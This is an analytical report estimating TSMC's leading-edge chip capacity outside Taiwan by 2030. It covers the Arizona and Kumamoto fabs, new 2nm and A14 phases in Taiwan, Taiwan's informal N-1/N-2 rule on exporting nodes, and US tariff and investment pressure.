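Construction dates are fairly easy to check because officials attend the groundbreakings, contractors bid for the work, and anyone can photograph a building. Capacity is harder to verify. Nobody outside TSMC and its suppliers can count the tools inside, and TSMC says only that the whole Arizona site will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers per month.

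The published capacity figures for individual fabs are old and come from journalists. In December 2022, AnandTech put fab 1 at around 30,000 wafers a month. The only figure for fab 3, around 25,000 wafers a month, is from 2024. AnandTech's *TSMC to Receive $6.6B Under US CHIPS Act* inferred it from TSMC's statement that year that the fab would be similar to the first two, with about twice the cleanroom space of a typical logic fab. No comparable figure exists for fab 4, but it will use the same nodes as fab 3.

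Fab 18 in Tainan provides another way to estimate the size of the Arizona fabs, because TSMC is copying its design as closely as the Arizona site allows, according to NIST. Tom's Hardware says the reported 60,000 3nm wafers per month came from two or three phases of Fab 18. That is 20,000 to 30,000 per phase, with AnandTech's 25,000 in the middle.

TSMC's current 2nm fabs support this too. If they reach 90,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026, as Tom's Hardware estimates, their five phases will average 18,000 each. At least one phase will have only just started by then, so a phase at full capacity must produce more than that.

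NIST's assessment also projects that each of the first three Arizona fabs will use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day at full production, so they are probably of similar size. Their projected water demand, however, rises by 20 percent with each fab, from 4.8 million gallons a day at fab 1 to 6.8 million at fab 3. The later fabs could be processing more wafers, or just washing each wafer more because they use newer nodes.

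These estimates are weakly supported. The 3nm and 2nm figures rest on the same press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and a copied building may contain a different number of tools. Still, 20,000 to 30,000 wafers per month is a plausible range for one Arizona fab. Six fabs of that size would make 120,000 to 180,000, which is consistent with TSMC's reported aim of at least 100,000 for the site.

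### Arizona's capacity at the end of 2030

The last table combines the sizes and dates. It assumes that each full fab can produce 20,000 wafers per month in the low case, 25,000 in the central case and 30,000 in the high case, and that capacity rises steadily during a ramp. In the central case, for example, fab 4 will be 11 months into an 18-month ramp at the end of 2030, so it will have about 61 percent of its full capacity, or about 15,000 wafers per month.

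Fab 5 appears only in the high case, in which TSMC starts volume production there in mid-2030 and is halfway through a one-year ramp by December. For A14, that start would come less than two years after Taiwan's.

| Installed capacity, wafers per month | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 (4nm and 5nm) | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Fab 2 (3nm) | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Total at 3nm to 5nm | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
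| Fab 3 (2nm and A16) | 12,500 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Fab 4 (2nm and A16) | 0 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Fab 5 (A14) | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Total at 2nm and below | 12,500 | 40,000 | 75,000 |
| All Arizona fabs | 52,500 | 90,000 | 135,000 |

The 3nm to 5nm total varies only with assumed fab size, because both fabs will be full in every case. The total at 2nm and below is six times as large in the high case as in the low one, mostly because of timing. If fabs 3 and 4 both started six months later than in the central case, their combined capacity at the end of 2030 would be about 28,000 wafers per month instead of 40,000.

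## The second Kumamoto fab and its change to 3nm

Apart from its Arizona fabs, TSMC is building only one fab abroad that will make chips at 3nm or below. It is in Kikuyo, a town in Kumamoto Prefecture in southern Japan, next to a TSMC fab that has made older kinds of chips since late 2024. TSMC is also building a fab in Dresden, Germany, but it will make chips at 12nm and older nodes, so it doesn't count toward leading-edge capacity.

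Both Kumamoto fabs belong to Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), a joint venture. TSMC owns about 86.5 percent of it, and Sony, Denso and Toyota own the rest. The Japanese government pays part of the cost and publishes a summary of each plan it agrees to support, so there are official capacity figures for each fab in Kumamoto, but not for each fab in Arizona.

### The original plan

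Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) approved the first plan for the second fab in February 2024. According to METI's summary, the fab would make 48,000 wafers per month at 6nm and 12nm, and a separate 40nm line would bring the total to 63,000. JASM expected to ship the first chips in the fourth quarter of 2027, mainly to Japanese customers, and to continue production for at least ten years. The planned cost was about $13.9 billion, or $12.2 billion without the 40nm line.

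Japan would pay up to 732 billion yen for the second fab and up to 476 billion for the first, according to a list of subsidised chip projects from METI (2025). The 40nm line gets no subsidy. Construction of the second fab began in October 2025, and TechNode's *TSMC begins construction of Kumamoto second fab with $13.9 billion investment* (2025) still described it as a 6nm fab that would start production by the end of 2027.

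### Four months of changes, then eight of waiting

The plan was in doubt within weeks. By December, news outlets were reporting that TSMC was considering 4nm for the site, and much of the heavy machinery had gone. When a reporter asked about this, Ryosei Akazawa, the minister in charge of METI, said TSMC had told the ministry there were "no changes to the approved plan" in timing, volume or node (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)*, 2025).

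Eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026, Wei told Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, that the fab would make 3nm chips to meet demand from AI. Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy* cites sources who said TSMC had known about the change to 3nm for at least a month or two. If they are right, Akazawa's assurance was out of date within weeks, and possibly already when he gave it.

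Besides AI, another reason for the change was weak demand for car chips, which was hurting TSMC's Japanese business, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Upgrade Kumamoto 2nd Plant to 3nm* (2026). The article also cites a report in the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun that the total investment would now be $17 billion.

Five days after Wei's announcement, Minister Akazawa said METI would first have to ask TSMC how much the company would invest and when the fab would start operating (METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026)).

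At the end of March, Taiwan's economics ministry approved the use of 3nm at the fab. Tseng and Shih (2026), in *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*, report that the fab will have a capacity of 15,000 wafers per month, and that it will install its equipment and come online in 2028.

METI approved the new plan on 16 October 2026, with a much lower capacity. The fab will make 6,000 wafers per month at 3nm, starting in December 2028, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026), which draws on the Japanese newspapers Asahi and Nikkei. This approval covers only a first phase, and TSMC intends to add capacity later if Japan provides more money.

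| Approval | Nodes | Wafers per month | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 2024 | 6nm and 12nm | 48,000 (63,000 with 40nm) | Q4 2027 |
| Taiwan, March 2026 | 3nm | 15,000 | 2028 |
| Japan, October 2026 | 3nm, first phase | 6,000 | December 2028 |

The two 3nm figures probably cover different things. Taiwan was deciding whether TSMC could take the technology abroad, so TSMC had good reason to ask for permission for the whole fab at once, while Japan was deciding what to subsidise. TSMC may also have cut its plans between March and October.

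METI changed the first fab's plan on the same day. The original plan, from June 2022, was for 55,000 wafers per month at 22nm to 28nm and 12nm to 16nm. The fab will now make 45,000, all at 22nm to 28nm. Excluding the 40nm line, the two fabs' combined approved capacity has fallen from 103,000 wafers per month to 51,000.

### Why the wafer count fell so far

According to Newtalk, METI says the large cut in capacity allows the fab to make higher-performance products. That is true but omits the main reason for the trade-off, which is cost. A 3nm wafer goes through many more steps than a 12nm one, and some of them need extreme ultraviolet machines, which are among the most expensive tools in any fab, so the same budget buys equipment for far fewer wafers.

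The original plan would have cost about $250,000 per wafer of monthly capacity ($12.2 billion divided by 48,000). TSMC's first $65 billion in Arizona was for three fabs, at 4nm, 3nm and 2nm. If each can make 25,000 wafers per month, that is about $870,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. At the Arizona price, $12.2 billion would buy about 14,000 wafers of monthly capacity in Kumamoto. On this rough estimate, the change of node could account for a fall from 48,000 to about 14,000 wafers per month, and the decision to approve only a first phase could account for the rest of the reduction.

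The same arithmetic suggests that the $17 billion reported in February was for more than 6,000 wafers. At 6,000, the cost would be $2.8 million per wafer, more than three times the Arizona figure. At 15,000, it would be $1.1 million, which is much more believable. The comparison is crude, because Arizona is an expensive place to build and the cost of a first phase includes the whole building. But it supports the idea that TSMC is planning a larger fab.

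The switch may have reduced TSMC's planned capacity abroad at 7nm and below. METI's summary doesn't split the original 48,000 wafers between 6nm and 12nm, but if more than an eighth were 6nm, the old plan had more capacity at 7nm or below than the 6,000 wafers now approved. The new plan is still better for AI processors, because the most powerful ones use 5nm-family nodes or newer.

### Who pays for the later phases

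Japan's chip fund doesn't seem to have the money for later phases. Its total budget is 2.17 trillion yen, according to the Japanese edition of the programme outline from NEDO, the government agency that pays out the subsidies. The maximum subsidies for the seven projects on METI's 2025 list add up to 2.16 trillion yen, so almost all of the budget was allocated before TSMC changed its plan.

The 732 billion yen set aside for the old fab may not be enough, because a $17 billion fab would need about 1 trillion yen at the same rate of support per dollar invested. This could be one reason METI approved the project in phases, though the ministry has not said so. It has included the money for the approved plan in its budget request for the fiscal year that starts in April 2027. Newtalk reports that the fab's final capacity will depend on how much Japan pays.

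Plan approval is also only the first step in getting the subsidy. According to NEDO's *Specified Semiconductor Funding Program*, a company gets its plan approved by METI, then applies to NEDO for the grant. After NEDO approves the grant, the company reports on what it has done and then receives the money. The subsidy covers at most half of the cost.

This arrangement gives TSMC a good reason to build what it has promised, because it has to spend its own money first. But METI's forecast doesn't have to be accurate. Japan can pay less if TSMC builds less, so an overoptimistic approval costs the government little.

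### How well approved plans have held up

METI has revised both of JASM's approved plans. The first fab began mass production in late 2024, in line with its planned date of December 2024, but its approved capacity has fallen by 18 percent and it has lost its most advanced nodes. The second fab's node and capacity have both changed, and production will start about a year later than first planned.

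Approved figures can also remain in official records after a company has abandoned them. In the summer of 2026, months after Wei had announced 3nm, the second fab's official capacity was still 48,000 wafers per month at 6nm and 12nm. Wei's announcement was the better evidence for the node throughout that period, but no new figure for the number of wafers came from Japan until October.

The 6,000 figure is still better evidence than the estimates for individual Arizona fabs, which come from old press reports and comparisons with Taiwan. TSMC had to give METI a specific number, and its subsidy depends on the plan that includes that number. The figure is also recent and covers a single phase of a fab already under construction, so it is less likely to be wrong than the 2024 plan was. It is a reasonable central estimate for 2030, but TSMC could build less, or more if it gets further funding early.

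### What Kumamoto adds by the end of 2030

Kumamoto adds nothing at 2nm and below, and only a little at 3nm. Focus Taiwan reported in April that Wei expected commercial production in 2028, but with a December start the fab will make almost nothing that year. Even a two-year ramp would bring the first phase to full capacity by December 2030. The original plan also allowed about two years, with first shipments in late 2027 and sustained production from December 2029.

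The first phase would then have about a quarter of the capacity of TSMC's 3nm fab in Arizona, which is likely to make around 25,000 wafers per month. If production began a year late and still took two years to ramp up, the first phase would have capacity for only 3,000 wafers per month by the end of 2030. Either way, it would add little to the total, since TSMC would have capacity for 65,000 wafers per month at 3nm and below in Arizona in the central case. The next table shows what different amounts of capacity in Kumamoto would add to that.

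| Kumamoto at the end of 2030 | Wafers per month at 3nm | Compared with the Arizona 3nm fab | TSMC's total abroad at 3nm and below |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 6,000 | 24% | 71,000 |
| Expansion to 15,000, half finished | 10,500 | 42% | 75,500 |
| Expansion to 15,000, finished | 15,000 | 60% | 80,000 |
| As large as an Arizona fab (hypothetical) | 25,000 | 100% | 90,000 |

The second row is already fairly optimistic. Suppose Japan funds the expansion in the fiscal year that starts in April 2028, and TSMC begins installing the extra tools a year later. If volume production takes another 12 to 24 months, as it probably will in Arizona, it would begin between April 2030 and April 2031. The expansion would be half finished by December 2030 only if everything went quickly. To have all 15,000 by then, TSMC would need the money sooner or would have to start before Japan promised it.

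The last row shows how much the answer could change if Japan became far more generous. Even then, Kumamoto would increase TSMC's capacity abroad at 3nm and below by less than 40 percent. Neither government has approved 3nm capacity on that scale.

TSMC's 3nm capacity in Taiwan is growing too. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that TSMC will open another 3nm fab in Tainan in the first half of 2028. It will start at least five months before the first phase in Kumamoto and, if it is the size of one phase of Fab 18, will add three to five times as much capacity.

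Capacity outside Taiwan has its own risks. In July 2026, an earthquake in Kumamoto disrupted production at JASM's first fab, which returned to normal by early August (Chiang (2026), *Kumamoto semiconductor production recovers, TSMC's Japan subsidiary returns to normal operations*). Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said after visiting Kumamoto that the earthquake had also slightly delayed construction of the second fab (SETN (2026), *台積JASM二廠興建受大震影響*). METI approved the December 2028 date three months later, so it presumably allows for the delay.

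## Expansion in Taiwan and government pressure over location

The share of TSMC's leading-edge capacity outside Taiwan depends as much on new fabs in Taiwan as on new fabs abroad. Arizona will probably have about 40,000 wafers per month at 2nm and below at the end of 2030. That would be 20 percent of the total if Taiwan has 160,000 and 10 percent if it has 360,000.

The governments of Taiwan and the United States both try to influence the share of TSMC's leading-edge capacity that is outside Taiwan. Taiwan wants the company's newest technology to stay at home, and the United States wants much more of the production to move abroad.

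### The 2nm fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung

TSMC makes all its 2nm chips at Fab 20 in Hsinchu, near its research centre in northern Taiwan, and Fab 22 in Kaohsiung in the south. Cliff Hou said in April 2026 that five 2nm fabs would start ramping up that year, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). Tom's Hardware lists them as two phases in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung, with a fourth Kaohsiung phase to follow.

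TSMC has said three things about how fast its 2nm capacity will grow:

- At its technology symposium in spring 2026, it showed a chart with growth of about 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028 for the whole 2nm family, which includes A16.
- In July, Wei said the figure "now is bigger".
- In October, he said that the family's annual capacity would more than double in 2027.

The October forecast may not be much higher than the first one. Growth of 70 percent a year multiplies capacity by 2.9 over two years. If capacity doubles in 2027, it has to grow by only 45 percent in 2028 to reach the same level. Wei's remark in July is the only clear sign that TSMC has raised its plan.

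Annual capacity also differs from the capacity installed at the end of a year. TSMC's 2nm fabs were ramping up during 2026, so their average capacity that year was well below their December level. If they grew steadily from 20,000 wafers per month to 90,000, the average would be 55,000. Doubling that average in 2027 would require steady growth to 130,000 by the end of the year, only 44 percent more than at the end of 2026. If they instead began 2026 at 40,000, doubling the average would require reaching 170,000, or 89 percent more.

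In June 2026, Tom's Hardware published a rough estimate of 90,000 for the end of that year, and there are few other recent public estimates. Growth of 70 percent a year would raise capacity to 153,000 at the end of 2027 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. Nearly all of that would be in Taiwan, because the first 2nm fab in Arizona is unlikely to start volume production before September 2028.

There is reason to doubt the 260,000 figure, though, because it would require about 43,000 wafers per month from each of the six phases in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. A phase of TSMC's 3nm fab in Tainan makes only 20,000 to 30,000, and six phases of that size would make 120,000 to 180,000. Either TSMC will build more 2nm phases than Tom's Hardware lists, the phases are unusually large, or the starting figure of 90,000 is too high.

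### More 3nm capacity in Tainan

TSMC is also adding 3nm capacity at its site in Tainan, Taiwan. One new fab is due to start volume production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028. Wei announced the second in October 2026, according to 张's transcript. If each is the size of an existing phase, they will add 40,000 to 60,000 wafers per month. The new 3nm fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto will probably add about 31,000 between them.

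Converting 5nm equipment to 3nm adds still more capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that Fab 18 in Tainan has four phases for 5nm and four for 3nm. Converting one of the 5nm phases could add roughly as much 3nm capacity as the whole second fab in Arizona. The gain would probably be somewhat smaller, because 3nm takes more steps and the converted tools would therefore process fewer wafers.

TSMC has not said how many phases it will convert. SemiWiki suggests a commercial reason to convert many of them: Samsung has reportedly fixed the low yields of its 5nm and 4nm processes, so TSMC faces more competition at those nodes than at 3nm, where TSMC's margins are higher.

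Converting 5nm equipment in Taiwan to 3nm lowers the overseas share at 3nm and below but barely changes it at 5nm and below, because that total already included the equipment. TSMC expects its combined 3nm and 5nm capacity to grow by 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, which would triple it. Neither the conversion nor this growth affects the share at 2nm and below.

### Where A14 will start

A14, the next full node after 2nm, will start in Taiwan. Its main site is Fab 25 in Taichung, central Taiwan, where TSMC is building four phases. *대만 TSMC, 내년 4월 '1.4나노 반도체' 시험생산...6개월 단축* (권, 2026), citing the science park's administration and others, reports that the schedule is about six months ahead of the original plan. Contractors should finish the first building in April 2027, the second around October 2027 and the last in 2028. Tom's Hardware expects TSMC to also start A14 at a third phase of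 the Hsinchu fab.

권 also reports that trial production will begin in Taichung once the first building is complete in April. That seems too early, since TSMC needs months to install and tune the tools. 黃 (2026), in *台積電1.4奈米開放設計 2028量產*, gives a more plausible schedule, with trial production in the second half of 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028. TSMC has released version 0.9 of the A14 design kit, the rules and models that customers use to design chips for a process. The industry generally considers that version mature enough for full design work.

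DIGITIMES's *預估台積電A14於1H28量產 同年產能為英特爾14A 7.5倍以上* (2026) forecasts volume production slightly earlier, in the first half of 2028, based partly on construction progress. It also forecasts that TSMC's A14 capacity that year will be at least 7.5 times Intel's capacity for its rival process, 14A.

Every A14 fab in Taichung lowers the overseas share of capacity at 2nm and below. The next table combines the phases that Tom's Hardware and 권 list, counting each at 20,000 to 30,000 wafers per month. It shows capacity once every phase is full, though the last Taichung phases may not be full until after 2030.

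| Site | Phases | Node | Wafers per month when full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 20, Hsinchu | 1 and 2 | 2nm and A16 | 40,000–60,000 |
| Fab 22, Kaohsiung | 1 to 4 | 2nm and A16 | 80,000–120,000 |
| Fab 20, Hsinchu | 3 | Probably A14 | 20,000–30,000 |
| Fab 25, Taichung | 1 to 4 | A14 | 80,000–120,000 |
| Total | 11 | 2nm and below | 220,000–330,000 |

TSMC will probably end up with more than this. It plans 13 more leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan, compared with five or six abroad, and some of these plants may not be in the table.

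### Taiwan's unwritten rule

Taiwanese officials say TSMC's overseas fabs must use older technology than its most advanced fabs in Taiwan. They call this "N-1" if the required gap is one generation and "N-2" if it is two. Officials have used both versions, and neither is written into law. Which one applies could determine whether Arizona makes any 2nm chips by 2030.

Wu Cheng-wen, the minister who heads Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, told the legislature in November 2024 that Taiwan could hold to N-1, according to 陳 (2026), in *德州2031才量產 台灣已拚1.4奈米*. But when an opposition legislator, Liu Shu-pin, asked him on 8 December 2026 whether TSMC was following N-2, Wu said it was. Liu then asked for the legal basis, and Wu admitted that the principle was not written down. 報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026) also quotes the premier, Cho Jung-tai, calling the principle a tacit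 understanding between the government and the industry.

The closest thing to a legal basis for requiring a gap between the nodes TSMC uses in Taiwan and overseas is Article 22 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025), which the legislature amended in April 2025. According to Taipei Times, companies need approval to invest in certain countries, industries or technologies if the investment is above a set size or could harm national security or the economy. Those criteria don't include such a gap.

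heise online's *Now official* describes the amendment as general, although its headline says that TSMC may not make chips with cutting-edge technology in the United States. The amendment lets officials attach conditions to an investment. TechSpot reports that they can also refuse an investment or revoke their approval, and that the fine for investing without approval is at most NT$1 million (about $30,800). TSMC takes in that much revenue about every six seconds, so only the power to refuse or revoke is a serious threat.

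How the ministry uses that power isn't very clear either. In November 2025, the lawyer Chen Yen-po told Focus Taiwan that the ministry had not yet updated its regulations to match the amended statute. He said that only TSMC's fab in Nanjing, China, was under specific restrictions, and that the company's other foreign investments were largely outside any regulatory framework.

The ministry does review them, though. It approved 3nm for Kumamoto in March 2026, and in July it let TSMC put another $20 billion into its Arizona subsidiary for fabs and packaging plants. That was the sixth such approval and brought the total to $44 billion, according to 中央社's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026). The total is only a sixth of the $265 billion TSMC has promised to invest in Arizona. The subsidiary could cover some of the rest with its earnings, loans and American subsidies, but TSMC will probably have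 to ask for approval again.

### One generation or two

TSMC's record in Arizona fits N-1 better than N-2. The table compares each advanced fab abroad with the newest node in volume production in Taiwan when that fab started or is due to start. It counts 4nm as part of the 5nm generation and A16 as part of 2nm, as TSMC broadly does.

| Fab | Node | Start of volume production | Newest node in Taiwan | Generations behind |
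|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona fab 1 | 4nm | Q4 2024 | 3nm | 1 |
| Arizona fab 2 | 3nm | Q3 2027, planned | 2nm | 1 |
| Kumamoto fab 2 | 3nm | December 2028, planned | A14 | 2 |
| Arizona fab 3 | 2nm and A16 | About March 2029, estimated | A14 | 1 |

Wu counts the gap differently, and told Liu that Taiwan would already have moved on to 1.4nm by the time the overseas 3nm fab began volume production, because 1.4nm would start in the second half of 2027. A14, the 1.4nm process, enters trial production then and volume production about a year later. The second Arizona fab is two generations behind if trial production counts, and one if it doesn't.

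Two questions remain open, the size of the gap and the stage of production that counts. The answers for 2030 also depend on when TSMC introduces the node after A14. TSMC started 3nm in 2022 and 2nm in late 2025, and expects to start A14 in the second half of 2028. At that pace, the next node might reach volume production in the second half of 2031 and trial production a year earlier. Extensions of A14 due in 2029 probably don't count as a new generation. Wu's rule of thumb is to multiply the current node by 0.7, which takes 1.4nm to about 1nm.

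| Version of the rule | Newest node allowed abroad at the end of 2028 | At the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| One generation, volume production counts | 2nm and A16 | 2nm and A16 |
| One generation, trial production counts | 2nm and A16 | A14, if the next node is on time |
| Two generations, volume production counts | 3nm | 3nm |
| Two generations, trial production counts | 3nm | 2nm and A16, if the next node is on time |

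TSMC's overseas capacity at 2nm and below is very unlikely to stay at zero until about 2031, as the strictest version of the rule would require. TSMC has openly been building a 2nm fab in Arizona since April 2025, and the ministry has since approved more money for the site. Wu was also willing to count trial production to make the 3nm fab comply, which suggests that officials adapt the rule to TSMC's plans at least as much as the reverse. A different government could be stricter, and the lack of a legal definition would make that easier.

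N-1 is a more realistic constraint, and it ties Arizona's schedule to Taiwan's. If the rule is judged by volume production, Arizona can start 2nm only after A14 has started in Taiwan. On current dates, A14 would start a few months before Arizona's 2nm production. But if A14 slipped to late 2029, a third Arizona fab ready in March 2029 would have to wait unless the government made an exception. 陳 reports that economics ministry officials have described their test only as a "time gap" between Taiwan and the overseas fab, which would let them make an exception.

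N-1 also makes it harder to start A14 in Arizona by 2030. GeekRadar reports that AMD plans to use A14 there, but neither AMD nor TSMC has given a date. In the optimistic case for Arizona, the fifth fab starts making A14 in mid-2030, probably before A14's successor has entered even trial production in Taiwan. TSMC could start the fab on 2nm or A16 instead.

### Washington's targets

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has given two different targets for US chip production. In September 2025, he told NewsNation that he had proposed a "50-50" split to Taiwan, in which the US would make half of the chips it needs and Taiwan would make the rest. In January 2026, he told CNBC that the aim was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's whole chip supply chain and production to America. He also threatened a tariff of around 100 percent on companies that did not build there.

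Neither number is comparable with TSMC's 30 percent. The 50-50 split refers to chips that Americans use, so TSMC could meet it while keeping most of its capacity in Taiwan to serve everyone else. The 40 percent covers a supply chain that includes old nodes, packaging, chemicals and equipment, and Lutnick did not say how to measure it.

In mid-2026, the press reported President Trump as saying that TSMC would double the size of its Arizona site and that the American share of the chip market would reach 50 percent. He did not say which chips the 50 percent figure covered.

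### The trade deal and its tariff formula

The two governments announced a trade deal on 15 January 2026, the day of Lutnick's CNBC interview. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would guarantee up to another $250 billion in credit. The general US tariff on Taiwanese goods would fall to 15 percent.

The terms published that day also linked relief from chip tariffs to building capacity in the US. While a Taiwanese company is building a fab there, it can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the special tariff on chips. Once it finishes the fab, the limit falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

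For a company with 100 units of finished American capacity, the exemption covers 150 units of imports. If the company sold all 250 units in the US, 40 percent would be American-made. Lutnick's target is also 40 percent, perhaps by coincidence, but of Taiwan's production rather than one company's American sales.

The formula also rewards construction more than production. A company that plans 100 units of capacity can import 250 under the exemption while it builds the fab, but only 150 once the fab is complete. It has to start another project to keep the larger allowance. This gives TSMC a reason to announce and begin American fabs early, but much less reason to fill them quickly. The exemption's value depends on the tariff rate, which Washington can change.

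In late 2026, Taiwan's economics ministry was planning to align the island's export controls with American ones under the agreement that followed the deal, according to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*. The relevant American rule restricts foreign-made products that rely on US technology, so this part of the deal concerns where chips are sold and has no direct effect on where TSMC makes them.

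The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes TSMC's new investment in July to the deal. The deal probably helped, but TSMC had signalled in October 2025, three months before the deal, that it would invest more than its earlier $165 billion. Wei gave customer demand as the reason.

The department also describes the investment as "four additional advanced semiconductor manufacturing facilities", for a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants. The four may not all be wafer fabs, because Wei had told analysts that the new plants include packaging.

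Trump was further off in December, when he said at the groundbreaking for the fifth Arizona fab that TSMC's investment was $365 billion. The company told Reuters that it was still $265 billion, GeekRadar reports.

### Taiwan's reply

Taiwan has rejected both of Lutnick's numbers. Cheng Li-chiun, the vice premier who led the trade talks, said in October 2025 that Taiwan would not agree to a 50-50 split. In February 2026, she said on Taiwanese television that she had told the Americans it was "impossible" to move 40 percent of the island's chip capacity. She argued that the industry depends on a network of suppliers and skilled people that Taiwan has built over decades, and that companies could expand in the US but the network as a whole would not move.

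Kung Ming-hsin, the economics minister, responded to Trump's 50 percent figure in July by saying that TSMC had announced 16 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, either planned or under construction, and that the US could never match that number however much it built (中央社's *經長：台積電在台灣將建16座廠 美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026)). Two weeks later, Wei counted 13 in Taiwan. Kung may have included some plants that were nearly finished.

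Construction schedules support Taiwan's ministers for 2030, but "never" is too strong, since TSMC could in principle build most of its new fabs abroad after that. The ministers also have a political reason to say it, because voters worry about losing the industry. If TSMC's Taiwanese fabs reach 220,000 wafers per month at 2nm and below, the low end of the earlier total, overseas fabs would need to make about 147,000 to account for 40 percent of capacity. That is nearly four times the central estimate for Arizona and almost twice the optimistic one. At 25,000 wafers per month each, it would take six full overseas fabs at 2nm and below, and TSMC has started work on only three.

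Lutnick's percentages are therefore best read as bargaining positions. Unlike the economics ministry's forecast of how capacity will split between Taiwan and the US, they don't come with a list of fabs and dates. Pursuing them can still shift capacity to the US by making it cheaper to build there or more expensive not to, but a fab that TSMC starts in response in 2027 will probably contribute little by 2030.

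TSMC has applied for tax relief on a proposed $22.6 billion plant in Brazos County, Texas, and says that tax incentives will decide whether it goes there, according to 陳. Even if Texas agrees, production at 2nm or below would not start until 2031, according to TSMC's application. The company is also considering more land in Arizona.

A lack of staff may limit expansion more than a lack of money, both in Taiwan and abroad. Wu told Liu that about 5,000 people a year earn semiconductor-related master's degrees or doctorates at Taiwanese universities, and that this is not enough. Cho said Taiwan could not supply all the staff for overseas fabs and that companies would have to train local people.

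## Estimates of the share outside Taiwan in 2030

Published forecasts of the American share of advanced chip capacity in 2030 range from 15 to 28 percent. They cover different nodes and companies, and none is specifically for TSMC's capacity at 2nm and below. This report estimates from the dates and sizes of individual fabs that about 12 percent of that capacity will be outside Taiwan at the end of 2030.

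### TrendForce's forecasts for the whole world

TrendForce published *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (2025) in March 2025, just after TSMC raised its Arizona plan to $165 billion. It estimated that Taiwan had 71 percent of the world's advanced capacity in 2021 and forecast that Taiwan would have 58 percent in 2030 and the United States 22 percent. The U.S. share was 11 percent in 2021, according to SemiMedia's *US advanced semiconductor capacity share projected to exceed 22% by 2030* (2025), and TrendForce expected South Korea's share to fall from 12 percent to 7 percent.

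TrendForce later raised its forecast for the US share in 2030 to 28 percent and put Taiwan's at about 55 percent, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (December 2025). The article mentions heavy investment, government incentives and new fabs under construction, but it doesn't explain why the US forecast rose six points in nine months.

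TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) defined "advanced" very broadly, as 16nm and 14nm or newer. The 2025 forecasts probably use the same definition, because the 2024 shares of 66 percent for Taiwan and 10 percent for the US fit the same series. By that definition, even TSMC's future fab in Dresden is partly advanced.

The forecasts also cover all chipmakers, not just TSMC. TSMC made no advanced chips in the US in 2021, so the entire 11 percent US share belonged to other companies. Some of them are expanding too, and SemiMedia credits both TSMC and South Korean chipmakers with the expected rise to 22 percent.

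Intel and Samsung both had 2nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). None of TSMC's 2nm capacity was outside Taiwan at that point, although some of the world's already was.

In May 2024, TrendForce expected Taiwan's share to fall to 55 percent by 2027. By the end of 2025, it had pushed that forecast back to 2030.

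TrendForce also made a forecast for TSMC alone, covering all its nodes. The US would have 6 percent of TSMC's capacity by 2035 and Taiwan more than 80 percent, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC expands US investment, Taiwan to retain over 80% capacity by 2030* (2025). The headline gives 2030 for the 80 percent, but the article's text points to 2035. The 6 percent is compatible with Wei's much higher figure of 30 percent. TSMC had capacity for about 1.4 million wafers per month in 2025. If that grows to 2 million by 2035, 6 percent would be 120,000 wafers per month, or six Arizona fabs of 20,000 each.

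IDC, another market-research firm, forecasts that contract chipmaking capacity across all nodes will grow by 2.8 percent a year in Taiwan, 8.4 percent in the US and about 10 percent in Japan from 2025 to 2029, according to SemiMedia. Over four years, that is 12 percent growth in Taiwan and 38 percent in the US. Taiwan's rate is far below the 70 percent a year by which TSMC plans to increase 2nm capacity, because most of the island's wafers are for older chips.

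### The economics ministry's 85 and 15

The published forecast closest to this question comes from Taiwan's economics ministry. The day after the January 2026 trade deal, Kung, the economics minister, said production capacity would be split about 85–15 between Taiwan and the US by 2030 and 80–20 by 2036 (Kapoor (2026), in *US, Taiwan reach trade deal with lower tariffs*). Chuang and Wang, in *Taiwan defends TSMC's US expansion as brain drain fears mount*, report that the forecast covers capacity below 5nm. Others report that it covers 5nm and below, which would include TSMC's first Arizona fab.

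News outlets disagree on what the percentages measure. Kapoor describes a split between two countries. Taipei Times (2026) calls the 80 percent a share of global capacity, and Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026) refers to the chips Taiwan will produce. The percentages can't be shares of global capacity, since 85 and 15 add up to 100 and leave nothing for Samsung's fabs in South Korea. The ministry must have either left out other countries or counted only TSMC.

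Kung was answering Lutnick's demand for 40 percent, so he had a political reason to give a high number for Taiwan. But his ministry reviews TSMC's applications to invest abroad and probably knows more about the company's plans than most forecasters do.

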